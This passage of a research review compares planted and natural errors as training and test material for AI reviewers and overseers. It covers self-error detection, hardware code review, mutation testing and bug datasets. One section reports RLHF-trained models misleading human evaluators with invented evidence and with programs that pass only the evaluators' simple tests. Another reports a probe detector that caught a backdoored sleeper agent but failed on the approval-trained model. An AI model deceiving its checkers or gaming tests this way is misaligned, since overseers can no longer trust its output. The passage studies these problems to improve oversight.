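Error types missing from the training cannot explain the result for multiplication. For each model, Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with a natural mistake and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where it occurred. The natural mistake appeared among them, digit for digit, at least 95% of the time for every model and 99% of the time for gemma-3. If gemma-3 had detected these mistakes as often as it detected inserted ones, it would have detected about 82% of its own errors instead of 20%. The researchers did not run this check for Sudoku, so the fall from 94% to 8% there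 may partly reflect errors that were missing from the training.

#### Why coverage was not enough

Even if training could have included a certain error, the model may not have met it in the situations where it makes that error itself. Wu and colleagues inserted errors at random steps, most of which the model would probably have got right. The wrong number then differs from the one the model would predict, and this mismatch may be enough for it to detect the error. There is no such mismatch when the model makes the mistake itself, because the wrong number is the one it predicted. If this explanation is right, the mismatch works like an artefact, because it marks inserted errors much more reliably than natural ones.

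The models' self-corrections fit this account. Qwen2.5 detected 78% of its own multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong step again.

Wu and colleagues considered another explanation, that checking a multiplication step may be as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because checking a move there is much easier than finding one, but recognition of natural errors still fell sharply.

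The training raised Sudoku solve rates by about 10 percentage points for two of the three models, though gains in multiplication were below 5 points. The researchers did not count how often the models corrected steps that were already right, so d′ is unknown. But a general tendency to report mistakes would make models recognize more errors of both kinds, so it can't explain the gap in recognition between them.

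#### When the checker is someone else

An overseer usually checks another's work, so its expectations may differ from what the work says, which probably makes natural errors easier to notice than they were for these models. Chen and colleagues' critic, for example, was trained on planted errors and became better at finding natural ones in other models' solutions. The failure that Wu and colleagues found should be most serious when a model checks its own work or that of a closely related model.

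People can also share a model's misconceptions. A reviewer who believes that the faulty `make_board` function creates separate rows will find nothing odd in it. An explanation of how Python lists work would help this reviewer, but more practice at noticing what looks odd would not. A course for people can include such explanations, but the models in this experiment only had examples to imitate. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people, so the size of the drop for them is unknown.

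### Real and artificial bugs in the same designs

Comparisons of planted and natural flaws often use different material for each, which makes it hard to tell whether the flaws or the material caused a difference in results. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoided this by using the same hardware designs for both. Twelve AI models read short descriptions of circuits in the language Verilog and, without running the code, judged whether each met its specification.

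For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug and a version with an artificial bug. The real bugs came from code-writing models that had tried to meet the specification and failed, so they were on-policy errors. The artificial ones were single automatic changes, such as a swapped operator. The twelve reviewers gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the bug in 28 of the verdicts on real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of those on artificial bugs (1.8%).

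Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug stands out because it changes one visible detail, while a model that writes a bug also writes the code around it to look right. These reviewers already catch about 98% of artificial bugs, so they would learn little from a course that uses them.

The counts make the size of the difference look more certain than it is. In a larger set of 114 designs, one weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for about half of the missed bugs, so it may also account for many of the misses in this comparison. The statistical test (p < 0.001) treated the verdicts as independent, although each bug received twelve verdicts. The direction of the difference is more certain, since ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than artificial ones.

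The reviewers wrongly rejected 22% of the correct versions in one comparison and 21% in the other. Similar rates were expected, because both comparisons used the same correct versions. False alarms were still the reviewers' main weakness. On the larger set, they rejected correct code 325 times and missed only 59 bugs. Harder planted flaws would not reduce false alarms, but practice with varied correct code might.

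#### Natural flaws need checking too

Mahmud also found that the supposedly real bugs in six pairs were not bugs. The "faulty" versions had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. These six pairs produced half the apparent misses in the original set of 120 designs. They also made the reviewers seem to have a blind spot for one code-writing model's errors, of which most reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50%. After Mahmud removed the mislabelled items, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none. Trainers who compare planted and natural flaws should therefore check the labels of both, because wrong labels may look like a failure of transfer.

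### Flaws for testing programs and flaws for reviewers

Software engineers have long used artificial bugs to judge whether a program's tests are good enough. They make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and count how many make at least one test fail. This works only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared tests that missed it with nearly identical tests that caught it. If the better tests also caught more mutants, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants, as 73% of the faults were. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and mutants could not represent the remaining 17%. Overall,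 tests that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) used a stricter measure than the earlier study and found a weaker connection. It compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. The two studies are compatible because a large collection of mutants can include useful substitutes for many real faults even if most of the mutants are poor substitutes.

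These results justify using mutants to evaluate tests, but they provide little evidence about training reviewers. A test's result depends only on what the program does, while a reviewer reads the code itself. A swapped operator can change a program's behavior in the same way as a real bug and still be much easier for a reviewer to spot.

Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder for tests to detect. Whether planted flaws are easier or harder to detect than natural ones therefore depends on who or what planted them and on how the checker works, so a trainer can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment.

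### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The natural flaws in AI output can also change when developers train a model on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects the people who check the output. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

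For the reading questions, a reward model trained on human judgements scored the answers. For programming, Wen and colleagues had noticed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. The training barely improved the share of correct outputs, but it changed how often people approved wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
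|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Each comparison used only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training, so easier tasks did not cause the increase in missed errors. In programming, for example, evaluators caught 70% of the incorrect programs the model wrote before the training and 52% of those it wrote afterward. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, against 540), so laziness does not explain the drop.

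The later model's wrong answers cited invented evidence that people found more believable, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the later program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but passed every test the evaluator wrote. A course built from the earlier model's mistakes would have prepared reviewers for errors that were becoming rarer, as Bowkis and colleagues' argument about approval predicts.

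#### Doubts about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the setup caused much of this effect. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

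Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also shortened about a third of the programming prompts. They report that the original researchers consider the limited information realistic, since human evaluators often can't check everything either.

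The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training on approval has so large an effect. The risk is probably greatest when neither the model nor whoever rewards it can easily determine what is true.

#### A detector that knew only planted deception

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had achieved an area under the ROC curve of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained for approval, the detector did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues adapted the method and tried many settings.

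The sleeper agent has a trigger that switches it from sound to flawed work, and the detector may have recognised the internal signs of that switch. A model that has merely learned to write persuasive answers may have no such switch. The doubts about the training matter less here, because even a faulty setup differs from deliberately teaching a model to deceive. The two models also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not show exactly why the detector failed. It does show that a detector's excellent results on a planted fault can be almost useless for predicting how well it will detect a similar fault that arose by accident.

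### Bugs that arise by accident

One way to get more realistic flaws is to give a model ordinary work and keep its mistakes. Asking a model for realistic mistakes can be unreliable. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the models often flagged the mistakes in their output or produced implausible ones.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to add new features to existing programs without breaking anything. When a change made an existing test fail, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the model to plant subtle bugs.

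The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like the bugs in real projects. The deliberate ones fell mostly into a few types, including shared-reference errors like the one in `make_board`. This may be partly because the instructions suggested shared references as one kind of bug to plant.

To compare the training value of the bugs, Sonwane and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on other bugs. They gave it about 1,200 more worked repairs from one source, then tested it on 500 real software problems. The results are averages of three runs:

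| Extra training material | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs planted deliberately by the model | 49.9% |
| An existing collection of synthetic bugs | 50.5% |
| Bugs restored by undoing developers' past changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |

Training on the accidental bugs gave the best score, but the gain over no extra training was only about ten problems out of 500. A smaller model did not improve after the same kind of training (41.1% to 40.4%), although reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs brought it to 42.2%. All of these scores measure repair, so they don't show whether training on accidental bugs would produce a better reviewer.

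Accidental bugs can also be unrealistic in other ways. The changes that introduced them affected an average of 4.2 files, while the real problems in the test involved 1.2. The method also keeps only bugs that existing tests catch, but reviewers are needed most for the bugs that tests miss. A failed test doesn't show where the error is, so a trainer would have to find it before using the program in a course, which loses some of the convenience of planting.

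Sonwane and colleagues expect the supply of accidental errors to shrink as models improve and break fewer tests. They suggest having the weaker model that is in training make the mistakes instead. For human reviewers, the best source is probably the assistant whose work they will check, because its accidental errors are the ones they will encounter.

### Selecting and mixing planted flaws

A trainer who already has many planted flaws can keep those that most resemble natural ones. Alrashedy, Hellendoorn and Orso (2023), in *Learning Defect Prediction from Unrealistic Data*, tried this with about 307,000 Python functions, some sound and some with planted bugs. They used a language model to convert each function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions had similar lists. They then ranked the functions by how close each one's list was to the nearest list from a much smaller collection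 of real bugs and their fixes.

They trained a detector called CodeBERT on part of the ranked material and then on the real examples. It classified 61.1% of real examples correctly with the nearest quarter of the functions, 55.9% with a random quarter, and 58.5% with all of them. Guessing would give about 50%. A second detector, CodeT5, did best with the nearest half, reaching 60.5% compared with 58.5% for a random half.

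Selection therefore seems to help, but it did not produce a good detector. The advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried four amounts of material and the best amount differed between detectors. More fundamentally, selection can discard unrealistic flaws but cannot add realistic ones that are missing, and some of the real functions had no close counterpart among the planted examples.

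Mixing several generators could fill some of these gaps and should also reduce the risk that a checker learns to ignore flaws that one generator rarely plants, as CriticGPT did with some types of error. Wei and colleagues point out that when a generator removes large sections of code, the solver mostly rewrites them and gets little practice with other kinds of repair. They made exercises from failed repairs to fill that gap.

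The largest gain in *BugPilot* came from training on a mixture of accidental bugs, synthetic bugs and bugs from past versions, after which the 32-billion-parameter model solved 54.6% of the problems. But this mixture contained about 9,000 worked repairs, compared with about 7,000 for the model that scored 51.9%, so the extra material may explain some of the difference. To isolate the benefit of variety, researchers would need to compare models trained on equal numbers of repairs from one source and from several.

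### Keeping one source for the final test

Even a varied course can give misleading results if the final test draws on the same sources. Eslamloo and Roy (2026) show how easily this happens in *RXSynth*. They collected 170 real Java bugs with their repairs and had a language model use them as patterns for 4,275 synthetic pairs of faulty and repaired code. They then trained classifiers to tell whether a single piece of code was faulty or repaired.

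When the researchers kept every synthetic relative of a test bug out of the training data, the classifiers' area under the ROC curve was only about 0.55 to 0.64. When they allowed such relatives, one classifier reached 0.83, even though bugs made from the same pattern were enough and the test bugs themselves did not have to appear in training. A trainer should therefore record which real flaw each planted one is based on, and use that real flaw and all its planted versions either for training or for testing, but not both.

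Natural flaws can have artefacts too. In a second task, the classifiers saw the faulty and repaired versions together and had to choose the faulty one. Two trained models were right 70.4% and 74.8% of the time on real bugs. But a rule that always chose the shorter version would have been right 84.7% of the time, because programmers often repair a bug by adding a check. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not make the code longer, the trained models did no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right more than 94% of the time on these pairs, so the bugs were recognisable without the difference in length.

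Testing on a generator not used in training will expose habits tied to the old generators, but it cannot replace a test on natural flaws. The artificial errors that Wu and colleagues inserted matched the models' own almost perfectly, and the problem appeared only in tests on the models' own mistakes. A test on natural flaws can also predict performance at work fairly well if flaws are about as common in it as in real work. In the bug-detection experiments with two-stage training, 65% of the detector's wrong-variable warnings were correct on the test. When the researchers ran the detector on other open-source projects and inspected 100 of its warnings, 50 were bugs and 10 were lesser problems worth fixing.

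Testing whether an overseer catches planted and natural flaws at different rates needs far fewer natural flaws than training does. If the overseer catches 80% of planted flaws and 60% of natural ones, a test with about 80 of each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trainer with only a few hundred well-labelled natural flaws could set aside about 80 for the test and use the rest in the final stage of training.
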